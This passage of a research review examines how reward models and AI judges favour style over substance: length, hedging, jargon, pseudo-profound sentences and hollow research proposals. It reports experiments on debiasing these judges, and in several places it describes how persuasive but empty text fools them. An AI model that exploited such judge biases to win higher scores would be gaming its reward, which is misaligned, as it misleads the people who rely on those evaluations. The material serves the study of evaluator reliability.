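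The reversal doesn't extend to every kind of question. On RewardBench 2, which covers a wide range of tasks, all five models still tended to give longer answers higher scores. Differences between the questions may explain some of that, so Fein and colleagues also compared 64 answers to each of 512 general requests. The correlation between length and score within each request was between +0.07 and +0.13 for the Skywork V2 models, and −0.06 for AllenAI's. Length is therefore only weakly related to the newer models' scores on open-ended requests, and longer answers may sometimes deserve the slightly higher score.

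### Removing a preference from inside the model

A reward model can also be corrected without retraining. Before it scores an answer, the model represents the whole answer as a long list of numbers, called activations. Fein and colleagues look for a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to the unwanted feature, and subtract it.

For length, they average the activations for wordy correct answers and those for concise ones, then take the difference between the two averages. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, and they scale it to have length 1. If h is the list of numbers for a new answer and p is the direction, the corrected list is

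h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far the answer lies along the direction. The number α sets how much to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it. For example, if h = (2, 1) and p = (0.6, 0.8), then p · h is 2.0. Subtracting 2.0 × p from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. The model then computes its score from the corrected list, with no retraining.

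For AllenAI's model, removing the direction for length raised accuracy on the long correct solutions from 56% to 76% and hardly affected accuracy on the short ones. The old model lost its preference for long solutions, which left it near chance on both. With the direction for hedging removed, the average loss of accuracy from hedging fell from 22.6 points to about zero. The models still preferred the direct version when they could identify the correct answer, and in most cases preferred the hedged version when they could not. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one point, and removing the hedging direction did not change it.

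The method worked poorly on two biases, one of which was agreement with the user. If a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they got right without the suggestion. Removing a direction for agreement often reduced this, but also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. For one Skywork V2 model on BigBench, harmful agreement fell from 37% to 16%, and helpful agreement from 57% to 17%.

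The other was a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely a text was under one language model than under nine others, and compared that with the reward the text received. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. They argue that removing a single direction from a reward model's representations can't eliminate this preference, because style is mixed with content in many ways.

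They did not look for a direction for jargon or vagueness. A simple feature such as a stock hedge may be easy to remove, but a generally profound manner could be as hard to separate from other features as the style of a particular model. Even if the removal succeeded, training might then exploit another bias.

### Agreement and disagreement by feature

Some of the disagreement between the three studies comes from the age of the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested models trained on Skywork's older data, while Wang and colleagues and Fein and colleagues mostly tested the V2 generation. Zhou and colleagues ran both generations on the same pairs. Their table gives the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after a feature was added to the worse answer and reduced in the better one, for two Skywork models built on the same version of Llama:

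| Feature | Older model | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Attractive formatting | 46.8% | 20.4% |
| Assertive tone | 21.6% | 6.3% |
| Specific details and technical terms | 18.3% | 7.9% |

The newer model is less easily misled on all four features, though far from immune.

The studies agree that length can affect scores independently of quality, but they differ on the direction. The older reward models tended to score longer answers to everyday questions higher. The newer ones penalise padding in mathematics and are close to neutral on length for general requests. Length alone is therefore a poor explanation for hollow answers from a language model trained with the newer reward models.

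Lists were the only feature that both people and reward models liked in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. The preference may depend on the question. When Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of formatting on a broad mixture of questions, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold text, but it also favoured lists when the questions asked for a how-to guide. None of the three studies varied whether an answer's structure seemed balanced. Large collections of comparisons are better suited to detecting its effect.

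The evidence on technical vocabulary is mixed. Jargon made little difference to the older models' scores on everyday questions, while Skywork-V2-8B appeared to reward psychological terms on questions about consciousness. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a later automatic search, lists "polished or prestigious language" among six features that another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, may reward. The evidence is firmer that reward models don't penalize unnecessary jargon, which people dislike, so training a language model on their scores would do little to discourage it.

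The findings on vagueness seem to conflict most sharply. The older models preferred broad overviews to specific explanations, yet Skywork-V2-8B rewarded invented specifics. Both results would make sense if reward models respond to signs that an answer is informative, such as wide coverage or a named source, whether or not the information is there. None of these studies tested that explanation directly. A suitable test would compare a specific answer to an ethical question with a vague one of equal length and polish.

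The results for confidence are the most consistent, at least for short factual answers, where all five reward models penalised expressions of doubt and the newer ones did so more heavily. This evidence comes from checkable questions, and its implications for hollow answers are unclear. The penalty could make a model less likely to express uncertainty about what a poem means, but it could also favour a clear verdict over an evasive one. The profound-sounding answer about promises to the dead would escape the penalty because it contains no position to express doubt about.

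## Tests with empty or nonsensical text

A rater may like ornate prose and still mark it down when it has no content. In the earlier formula for a rater's score, b is the weight on style and w is the weight on substance. Most of the rewriting experiments measured something close to b. To learn about w, researchers have given raters text with little or no content, from single meaningless sentences to research proposals with the research content removed.

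### Pseudo-profound sentences

In a 2015 study, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate how profound sentences were on a scale from 1 to 5. Thirty of the sentences were pseudo-profound, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us". Twenty of these came from two websites that insert impressive words at random into grammatical sentences, and the other ten were vague remarks from the Twitter feed of the spiritual writer Deepak Chopra. The study also used ten mundane sentences, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention", and ten motivational ones, such as "Your teacher can open the door, but you must enter by yourself".

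Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave the same sentences and instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4 and five smaller models. GPT-4 rated the pseudo-profound statements 3.70 on average, compared with 2.56 for people. The paper counts any rating below 3 as "not profound", but the scale labels 2 as "somewhat profound", 3 as "fairly profound" and 4 as "definitely profound". People's average therefore falls between "somewhat" and "fairly profound", and GPT-4's between "fairly" and "definitely profound".

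GPT-4, however, overrated all three kinds of sentence by similar amounts, so it showed no particular preference for nonsense. It also ranked them in the same order as people did, with mundane sentences lowest, pseudo-profound ones in the middle and motivational ones highest. A judge that overrates everything equally does no harm in preference training. The smaller models Flan-T5, Vicuna and two versions of Meta's Llama-2 are more worrying because they overrated pseudo-profound statements more than the other sentences, which can change which text wins. The sixth model, Tk-Instruct, rated the sentences lower than people did, including the motivational ones.

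Profundity ratings also do not measure quality. The sentence about newborn babies deserves a low profundity score although it is clear and true, and a judge might well prefer it to the one about consciousness as an answer to a question about childcare. Some statements in these collections are also meaningful. Herrera-Berg and colleagues made a further set by swapping nouns in the original statements, and most readers could explain their example from it, "Forgiveness means letting go of the hope for a better past".

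They also collected 30 new pseudo-profound statements from the same kinds of sources. Ratings for the new statements did not differ from those for the published ones, so the models are unlikely to have relied on memory of the 2015 study.

Changing the instructions had a large effect on GPT-4's ratings only when the new instructions included examples of nonsense. Two of the ten prompts quoted either one or three pseudo-profound sentences and explained that their words meant nothing in combination. With either prompt, GPT-4's ratings of the pseudo-profound statements fell to about the human level, while its ratings of mundane and motivational sentences hardly changed. Once warned that some sentences would be empty, GPT-4 could evidently tell them from the motivational ones. It may have relied partly on vocabulary, since the examples resembled the test sentences. The original instructions presented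 the task as part of a study of "how people experience the profound", which gives a rater little reason to suspect nonsense. The MT-Bench judge prompt similarly lists depth as a quality to consider but doesn't mention text that only seems deep.

The remaining prompts included instructions either to think step by step or to compare each statement with a mundane or motivational sentence first. None of these prompts helped. The models had to reply with a single token, the rating itself, so they could not write out any steps. The result does not apply to models that reason at length before they answer.

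The study also compared versions of Llama-2 with and without RLHF, a form of preference training. The version with RLHF rated every kind of sentence as more profound. Herrera-Berg and colleagues call this a hint that RLHF makes models too credulous. The evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of models, and Meta had also trained the RLHF version on sample answers. There is no sign that RLHF made Llama-2 favour pseudo-profound sentences in particular, since a statistical measure of how much the overrating depended on the kind of sentence was 0.13 without RLHF and 0.09 with it.

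### Nonsense as literature

All of those models date from 2023 or earlier. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, has tested much newer ones on fiction. In 2025 he argued that GPT-5's stories were tuned to appeal to other language models rather than human readers. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 news report in The Star, describes a later experiment on how GPT models judge such writing.

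Heilig began with three deliberately flat sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. One of the most extreme began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". He tested only OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which was then the newest. He asked them to rate the texts out of 10 for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times. They consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on.

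The result with reasoning is important because the 2023 study tested models without reasoning. But The Star doesn't report the scores, the number of trials or any response from OpenAI. Without the scores, readers can't tell whether the rise was small, such as from 3 to 4, or large, such as from 3 to 9.

Even a large rise in scores would not prove that the models failed to notice the text was empty. The starting text is so bland that a human critic might give it 2 out of 10 and give the nonsense 3 for its imagery. Real poems can also have literary quality without making plain sense. In a Czech experiment, *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), readers rated how much sense poems made. Modern poems by human authors averaged 1.61 and nonsense poems by human authors 1.71, which was not a statistically significant difference. Modern poems by AI scored higher, at 2.49. A judge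 that marked down every text with little obvious sense would therefore mark down much serious poetry. In a clearer test, researchers would separately ask the models what Heilig's sentences mean, and have people rate the same texts. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the work, told the news agency AFP that he was not sure people would be very different.

Heilig also added nonsense to an argument and asked GPT to evaluate it. This is closer to the problem of hollow answers, because the nonsense accompanies an argument that it does nothing to strengthen. The addition could make GPT's verdict better or worse. A judge with that fault is unreliable, but training on its verdicts would lead a model to write nonsense only if the nonsense raised scores on average across the answers the model already tends to write.

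According to Heilig, AI companies could pass such preferences from one version to the next by using models to judge other models. The effect persisted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which fits that explanation. It also fits the simpler explanation that models from the same company share much of their training data and methods.

His test phrases may have become less useful since he first published details of a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT describing some of them as a "literary experiment", and suspected that OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. Newer training data could also include the phrases. In either case, a low score for one of those phrases would no longer show that a model can recognise unfamiliar nonsense.

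An experiment with a DeepSeek model appears to conflict with Heilig's. *What is Good?* (2026) removed features from literary passages, whereas Heilig added them to a plain text. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the model's quality scores only slightly, while damaging the structure lowered them much more. Removing all the literary features at once lowered the scores by 5.6 points. The model may have recognised some of the passages and scored them higher because of their reputation, which would hide part of the effect of plainer words.

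Both results could be correct, even apart from the difference in models. Adding grand vocabulary to three flat sentences might have a large effect, even if removing it from a well-built passage has a small one. A judge that responds to structure also doesn't necessarily respond to content. It could still reward the profound-sounding answer about promises to the dead, even if vocabulary affects it less, because that answer has an obvious structure, with one consideration, an opposing one and a resolution.

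### Research ideas with the substance removed

A sentence or two gives a rater little to work with. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, used complete research ideas instead. They built a collection called SciStyleBench by taking ideas from 600 papers at two machine-learning conferences and having a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite them. It has 15 versions of each idea, including the original.

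Some versions change only the presentation. For example, "Plain Core" strips out the rhetoric, and "Grand Narrative" adds broad, visionary framing. Others change the substance. "Hollow" removes the substantive support but keeps the persuasive presentation, "Flawed" introduces logical weaknesses, and "Enriched" adds information. Four versions combine several changes. "Deceptive Hollow" adds visionary framing and claims of novelty to a hollow idea, so it is the closest version in this collection to a hollow answer in profound-sounding style.

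AI judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did so once with no other reading, once with the titles and abstracts of papers from the same field, and once with the titles and abstracts of 50 papers related to the particular idea. Ji and colleagues summarise the scores with three measures:

Style Bias Index = average size of the gap between a restyled version's score and a paraphrase's score

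Substance Recognition Rate = share of pairs in which the version with more substance scores higher

Adversarial Win Rate = share of pairs in which a substantive idea in plain style scores higher than a weak idea in persuasive style

The paper's formula for the first measure subtracts the plain version's score from both scores, but the subtractions cancel. The index also ignores the direction of the gap. A judge that adds half a point for grand language gets 0.5, as does one that deducts half a point, so a high index shows that style affects the scores but not whether it raises or lowers them. Random variation in the scores also raises the index.

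The second measure compares Enriched with Plain, Plain with Hollow, and Plain with Flawed. Across four general-purpose judges and the three reading conditions, the Style Bias Index averaged 0.566 points, the Substance Recognition Rate 50.4% and the Adversarial Win Rate 55.4%. Style changed the clarity scores most, by 1.185 points, which is partly legitimate because a wordy version may be less clear. The 0.702-point change in feasibility is harder to justify, since grander wording doesn't make an experiment easier to carry out.

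A win rate of 55.4% looks like little more than guessing, but the average conceals enormous differences between the judges. These are each judge's results, averaged over the three reading conditions (the last number in each Qwen and Llama name is the model's size in billions of parameters):

| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 80% | 90% |
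| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 62% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 46% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 14% | 12% |

Without Llama-3.1-8B, the average Adversarial Win Rate would be 70%. The judges were all small or openly available models, so the averages are a poor guide to how the leading commercial models would perform as judges.

The smallest model did best, and the larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one. Tied scores may explain some of this. Both rates count a tie as a failure, so a judge that gave every idea the same score would get 0% on each, while one that guessed without ties would get about 50%. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for scientific reviewing, came close to giving every idea the same score. When it was given papers from the same field, its Style Bias Index was only 0.078 and both rates were zero. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest Style Bias Index of the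 four general-purpose judges, so it may also have given many versions the same score.

Ties are a less likely explanation for Llama-3.1-8B, which appears to prefer the profound-sounding style itself. When the model was given nothing else to read, restyling an idea changed the idea's score by an average of 1.354 points, and a substantive idea in plain style outscored a weak idea in profound-sounding style in only 1% of pairs.

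Giving the judges relevant papers did not make them harder to fool. The average Adversarial Win Rate was 58% with no papers, 55% with papers from the field and 53% with papers chosen for the idea. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 75% with no papers to 42% with papers chosen for the idea. Its Style Bias Index also fell, from 0.487 to 0.202, so the papers may have made its scores more uniform and produced more ties.

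A high Adversarial Win Rate is also ambiguous, because it can come from weighting substance heavily or from penalizing grand language. Suppose the plain idea leads by two standard deviations in substance and the weak idea leads by two in style. By the earlier formula, the plain idea wins by 2w − 2b. A judge with w = 1 and b = 0.3 prefers the plain idea by 1.4 points. A judge with w = 0.1 and b = −0.6 produces the same margin while giving substance little weight, mostly because it penalizes grand language.

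The Substance Recognition Rate is supposed to separate these two judges, but it does so imperfectly because neither pair changes the substance while holding style fixed. The Hollow version keeps its persuasive presentation, so a judge that penalises such language could choose the Plain version without detecting that anything was missing. The Enriched version has more information and is probably longer, so a judge that favours length would be more likely to choose it.

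The rewrites meant to preserve an idea's substance mostly did so. Two people checked a sample of 320 pairs and judged the substance unchanged in 93%. The figure was 87.5% for "Ultimate Hype", which combines visionary framing, claims of novelty and promised applications. The published breakdown covers only rewrites meant to preserve substance, so it doesn't confirm that the Hollow versions were as empty as intended.

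Style also changed which ideas a judge would select. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in one style and compared the top of the list with the ranking of the plain versions. On average, 4.6% of the top 5 changed, and 15.9% of the top 30. These figures probably understate the advantage of ornate writing, because every idea in a ranking had the same style, whereas in best-of-N sampling an ornate answer can compete with a plain one.

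Research ideas resemble full answers more than single sentences do, but a judge can more easily tell when something is missing from them. A proposal normally includes a problem, a method and a way to test the result, so a missing method is easy to notice. An answer about whether to keep a promise to the dead has no standard parts, so a profound-sounding one can omit the verdict, the exception and the reason without looking incomplete. Judges that fail to notice empty research ideas may well do worse on such questions.

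### Instructions and style detectors

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to consider the influence of style before it scores an idea. Ji and colleagues tried this, and also trained a separate model to detect style and gave its output to the judge. The table shows the Adversarial Win Rate for each approach, again averaged over the three reading conditions.

| Judge | No help | Instruction about style | Trained style detector |
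|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90% | 77% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63% | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 57% | 77% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 15% | 94% |
| Average | 55% | 57% | 90% |

The instruction raised the average by only two points. It helped Qwen3.5-27B considerably but made the best judge worse. A general warning about style seems less useful than the examples of nonsense that helped GPT-4, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

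The detector outputs a description of the text's type of style, how far its presentation departs from neutral, and what the judge should disregard. It does not score or rewrite the idea. For a verbose text, the description might include an instruction not to reward the elaboration. To train the detector, the researchers gave one copy of a judge the correct description of each text's style and another copy the detector's description. They left the judge unchanged and adjusted the detector until the two copies produced similar scores.

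With the detector, the average Substance Recognition Rate also rose, from 50% to 76%. The Style Bias Index fell only from 0.566 to 0.501, and it increased for the two largest judges, from 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The detector therefore helped mainly by improving how well the judges separated strong ideas from weak ones, and style still affected their scores.

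Ji and colleagues also had a strong general language model, with no special training, write the style descriptions. With these descriptions, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the plain substantive idea in 100% of the adversarial pairs, but its Substance Recognition Rate fell from 80% to 50% and its Style Bias Index doubled from 0.64 to 1.28. This made it much like the judge with the negative b, which reliably rejects dressed-up ideas but is worse at recognising substance. If a developer used such a judge in training, the model being trained might learn to write empty answers in a plain style.

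The trained detector avoids that failure on SciStyleBench, but it may not work on other text. Ji and colleagues do not report separating the ideas used for training from those used for testing, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the rewrites. The detector may have learned to recognise DeepSeek-V3's way of removing the substance from a research proposal. A fairer test would use new questions about ethics or literature, with empty answers from a different writer.

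## What large collections of comparisons and human readers show

The experiments described so far used text that a researcher or a model had deliberately altered. Large collections of ordinary comparisons separate causes less cleanly but cover many more features. People made a large share of the judgments in these collections, which helps show whether automatic raters learned their preferences from people.

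### Noticing a quality and caring about it

*JudgeProfile*, by Cao and colleagues, separates two reasons judges may disagree about an answer. They may differ in perception, which is their view of which of two answers has more of some attribute, such as clarity or technicality, or in prioritisation, which is how much that attribute counts when they choose a winner. For example, one judge may find an answer vague when the other doesn't, or both may find it vague but only one counts that against it.

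Their collection holds 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources. Each of the 21 AI judges chose a winner for every pair. In separate requests, it also picked the answer with more of each of 87 attributes, once with the answers in each order. The researchers counted a reading only if the judge picked the same answer both times. They then estimated each judge's priorities by fitting the formula

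P(judge picks answer A) = σ(c + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and c is a constant. Each d is +1 if answer A has more of the attribute, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if there is no consistent reading. The weights w are the priorities. In one version of the fit, the judge Gemma-4-31B had a weight of 0.52 for following instructions. If answer A otherwise had a 50% chance of winning, following the instructions better would raise that to 63%. The formula correctly predicts about 82% of the judges' choices.

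Judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute readings that both had given consistently. With only one reading per attribute and no consistency filter, their agreement falls to 69.5%, so many of their perceptions are unstable.

Judges agreed much more about style than about correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 93% of the time on which answer was more technical, and about as often on which was wordier. They agreed only 64% of the time on which was more factually accurate, where chance would give 50%. The average judge also had a consistent reading of the final answer's correctness in fewer pairs (35%) than of verbosity (65%).

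If correctness can't be judged consistently, d is zero and correctness doesn't affect the predicted verdict, however large its weight. Many preference-only questions have no correct final answer, so the outcome must depend more on other attributes.

### The attributes of winning answers

Cao and colleagues report both the preferences recorded in the pairs' existing labels and the preferences of the 21 AI judges. People labeled about two-thirds of the pairs, AI models labeled a tenth, and the labels for the rest came from benchmarks with their own criteria.

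The table's first column of figures shows how often the answer with more of an attribute was labelled as preferred. AI judges decided which answer had more of it. The second column shows the average size of the attribute's weight in the judges' own choices, scaled so that 1 is the average for all 87 attributes. It doesn't show whether the weight was positive or negative.

| Attribute | Answer with more of it won, by the labels | Size of weight in AI judges' choices |
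|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 64.9% | 0.64 |
| Depth | 64.7% | 0.27 |
| Qualification | 64.6% | 0.64 |
| Specificity | 64.1% | 0.59 |
| Technicality | 63.7% | 0.51 |
| Linguistic complexity | 63.1% | 0.46 |
| Verbosity | 58.7% | 0.80 |
| Acknowledgement of limitations | 58.5% | 1.04 |
| Abstraction level | 56.6% | 0.31 |
| Insightfulness | 69.7% | 1.36 |
| Final-answer correctness | 78.8% | 3.94 |

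The labels favour every part of profound-sounding style, but they also favour almost every other attribute. For 84 of the 87 attributes, including opposites such as verbosity and conciseness, the answer with more of the attribute won more often than not. Good answers may have more of most qualities, or judges may credit an answer they like with qualities it lacks. If we rank the attributes by how strongly they predict the label, the middle one reaches 64.9%, and none of the first nine in the table exceeds that. Assertive or technical answers therefore win about as often as answers with more of a typical attribute, and abstract or wordy answers win less often.

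More specific answers won 64.1% of the time, compared with 56.6% for more abstract ones, which is evidence against a simple preference for vagueness. The preference could still be for answers that only seem specific, because an AI judge decided which answer was more specific and may have given credit for invented details.

In the judges' own choices, depth has the smallest weight of all 87 attributes and abstraction level the second smallest. This is partly an effect of the method, because depth overlaps with explanatory depth, detail, breadth and elaboration, and the formula divides the credit among them. The weights do show that the judges reward what they perceive as substance. In a separate summary for 19 of the judges, which shows whether each attribute raises or lowers a judge's preference, the average weight is positive for both correctness (4.29) and insightfulness (1.39).

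Insightfulness is the more troubling of the two because profound-sounding style could affect how judges rate it. A judge may give little direct weight to abstract language but still rate an answer as more insightful because its language is abstract. The formula would then attribute the win to insight. The fitted weights don't show why a judge calls one answer more insightful than another.

The pooled figures also combine sources with very different results. The wordier answer won 79% of the time in Nectar, which has AI labels, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, which has labels from a benchmark. Cao and colleagues attribute such reversals to both the labels and the way each source paired its answers. Individual judges also differ. Mistral-Small-24B's largest positive weight was on formatting, whereas for most other judges it was on correctness, calibration, sound strategy or following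 instructions.

### Style in rankings of models

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) were more critical of AI judges in an earlier study, *Style Outweighs Substance*. They changed the instructions for the Arena-Hard ranking so that the judge gave an overall preference and separate preferences for completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the ranked models, style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with overall scores, averaged over four judges, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

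The correlation is suspiciously close to 1. The judge gave all its verdicts together, so its overall preference may have influenced its style score. Cao and colleagues collected each verdict in a separate request and found that correctness had far more weight than any measure of style. The two studies also used different judges, and the older study's four judges date from 2023 and 2024.

Feuer and colleagues' second experiment gives better evidence because they altered the answers. They changed the top-scoring model's answers in one of four ways, then had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

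| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The factual change barely alters the style, so it comes close to the missing test of how much a rater rewards substance. A fall of 13% is small for an error that could ruin an answer. But the judge had no answer key and may have missed many of the errors, so the small fall doesn't necessarily mean that it gives accuracy little weight. The changes also differ greatly in extent, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the factual error affects only one. Extreme compression may have removed useful explanation, despite instructions to keep every factual claim.

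People's votes also depend on presentation. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to its visitors' votes. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind the site, introduced a correction for style in August of that year. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that they added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. With length alone, the formula becomes

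P(answer 1 wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂ + g × (L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ + L₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the strengths of the two models, L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of their answers, and g is the effect of length, which the fit estimates from the votes. Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02.

After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had the largest effect, and formatting mattered much less. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking based on people's votes, which also corrects for length and formatting, as well as for loading time.

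Li and colleagues warn that length may correlate with quality, for example when an answer includes its reasoning. The correction would then remove credit the longer answer deserved. The correction also doesn't account for most features of profound-sounding style, so a model that wrote compact paragraphs full of abstract nouns and confident assertions would keep any advantage these gave it.

### Balance and confidence

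The evidence on balanced-seeming structure is much less direct. None of the 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile* describes an answer that sets two sides against each other in matching phrases. The nearest ones concern fairness, limits and doubt. The percentages again show how often the answer with more of the attribute was the one the labels favoured:

- neutrality: 65.6%
- qualification: 64.6%
- acknowledgement of limitations: 58.5%
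- caution in framing: 57.5%
- expressions of uncertainty: 55.7%
- hedging: 54.3%

Only neutrality predicts the label better than the middle attribute does, by less than a point, and the average judge assessed neutrality consistently in just 18% of pairs. These figures don't show a special preference for balance. They also don't distinguish answers that weigh two considerations from hollow ones that merely name them.

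The labels favour assertive answers and qualified ones about equally. These preferences are compatible because a writer can be confident about a qualified claim. "The promise holds unless keeping it would bankrupt you" limits the claim without expressing doubt, whereas "I'm not sure whether the promise holds" expresses doubt and gives no such limit. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised the second kind of sentence in short factual answers. In the *JudgeProfile* collection, hedging is close to neutral, while calibration, or confidence that matches the evidence, predicts the label 75.2% of the time.

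The profound-sounding answer about promises to the dead might therefore benefit both from seeming qualified ("on the one hand", "on the other") and from sounding assured ("ultimately"). Whether this style would mislead raters depends on whether they notice that the answer leaves out when the promise lapses.

### What people find profound

People rated the pseudo-profound sentences from the earlier tests lower than GPT-4 did, but many still found them profound to some degree. In the first experiment in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015), 279 students gave ten randomly assembled sentences an average rating of 2.6 out of 5. More than a quarter of the students averaged above 3 ("fairly profound"), and only 18% averaged below 2.

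A later experiment with 114 adults also included meaningful motivational quotations and mundane statements. Nonsense received an average rating of 2.72, only a third of a point below the quotations (3.05) and well above the mundane statements (1.44). Twenty-two participants gave unusually high ratings even to mundane statements, and they also rated the nonsense higher than the other participants did. Some of the apparent taste for nonsense is therefore a habit of giving high ratings.

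People who did better on a set of reasoning problems gave nonsense lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.33. For motivational quotations, the correlation was −0.12 and not statistically significant, so these people weren't dismissing everything that sounded deep. The contrast was weaker in the next experiment, where the correlations were −0.21 for nonsense and −0.14 for motivational quotations.

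People's ratings also depend on how the question is worded. Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020), in *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, asked 200 Americans how profound ten of the same nonsense sentences *sounded*, meaning how much they seemed to be about the meaning or nature of existence. The average was 3.68 out of 5, about a point higher than when Pennycook and colleagues asked how profound such sentences were. GPT-4's average rating for profundity was 3.70, almost the same as people's rating for sound. That may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if GPT-4 had rated how the sentences sounded instead of what they meant.

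Evans and colleagues mainly studied scientific nonsense. They took real physical laws and replaced the central words with random terms from a physics glossary, producing phrases such as "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". Among 1,948 Americans, those who found these statements more truthful also tended to find pseudo-profound sentences more profound.

In earlier research on unnecessary technical language, lay people accepted scientific explanations more readily when the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience terms, and the jargon especially helped poor explanations. Experienced readers rated scientific abstracts more highly when they contained irrelevant equations. People also thought paintings were better when they had pseudo-profound titles.

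In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people rejected the jargon version about four times out of five, but they saw it beside a plain version with the same content. Readers of ordinary answers, including most people who label them for training, don't have a plain version to compare, which may explain why the experiment seems to conflict with the findings above.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared annotators' overall scores with the errors they marked. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered the scores much less than other errors did. The annotators also found it hard to judge specific errors separately from general quality, and the researchers suspect that first impressions affected both judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that annotators who are short of time may rely on superficial features. When an answer has both strengths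 and weaknesses, they may judge it by whichever is more noticeable.

### Experts, lay readers and AI judges on the same texts

If inexperience and haste explain people's liking for impressive prose, experts should share it less. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared ratings of the same very short stories. About 60 people and 60 language models each wrote stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The expert raters were two psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing. The lay raters were 96 British residents, and the AI judges were versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. These are the average creativity ratings out of 5:

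| Raters | Stories by people | Stories by AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | −1.25 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | +1.20 |
| AI judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | +1.85 |

Contrary to the experts' verdict, lay readers and AI judges both preferred the AI stories. The AI judges' preference was about 50% stronger than the lay readers'.

Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for measurable features that predicted the ratings. Lay readers and AI judges gave higher ratings to stories that used a larger number of different words (coefficients of 0.37 and 0.42), but the coefficient for experts was only 0.03. Lay readers and AI judges also gave lower ratings to more original stories, measured by how much a story's content differed from other stories with the same three words (−0.32 and −0.58). Experts rated the more original stories higher (+0.56).

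The number of different words mostly reflects length, and the AI stories were longer. The predictors did not include whether a person or an AI wrote the story, so an apparent preference for long stories could be a preference for something else typical of AI stories. The experts had to guess whether a person or an AI wrote each story, and were right 94% of the time. If they disliked AI writing on principle, they would have given it lower scores.

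In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI judges, but no lay readers, graded the same 15 legal exam essays. All the graders had the official marking rules and a model answer. Their average marks were close together on 12 of the essays.

The other three essays reached the right conclusion but left out the legal provision that justified it. The marking rules don't cover that case. One examiner gave the essays 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 AI judges, 22 scored close to the lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. The three judges that the researchers studied most closely all mentioned the missing provision in their explanations but gave it little weight.

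This result is relevant to hollow answers, which also tend to leave out the reason for a conclusion. But two of the three experts were just as forgiving, so it doesn't show a fault peculiar to AI. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that developers often choose AI judges for their agreement with a panel of people. This practice eliminates judges that agree with a strict minority of the panel instead of the majority.

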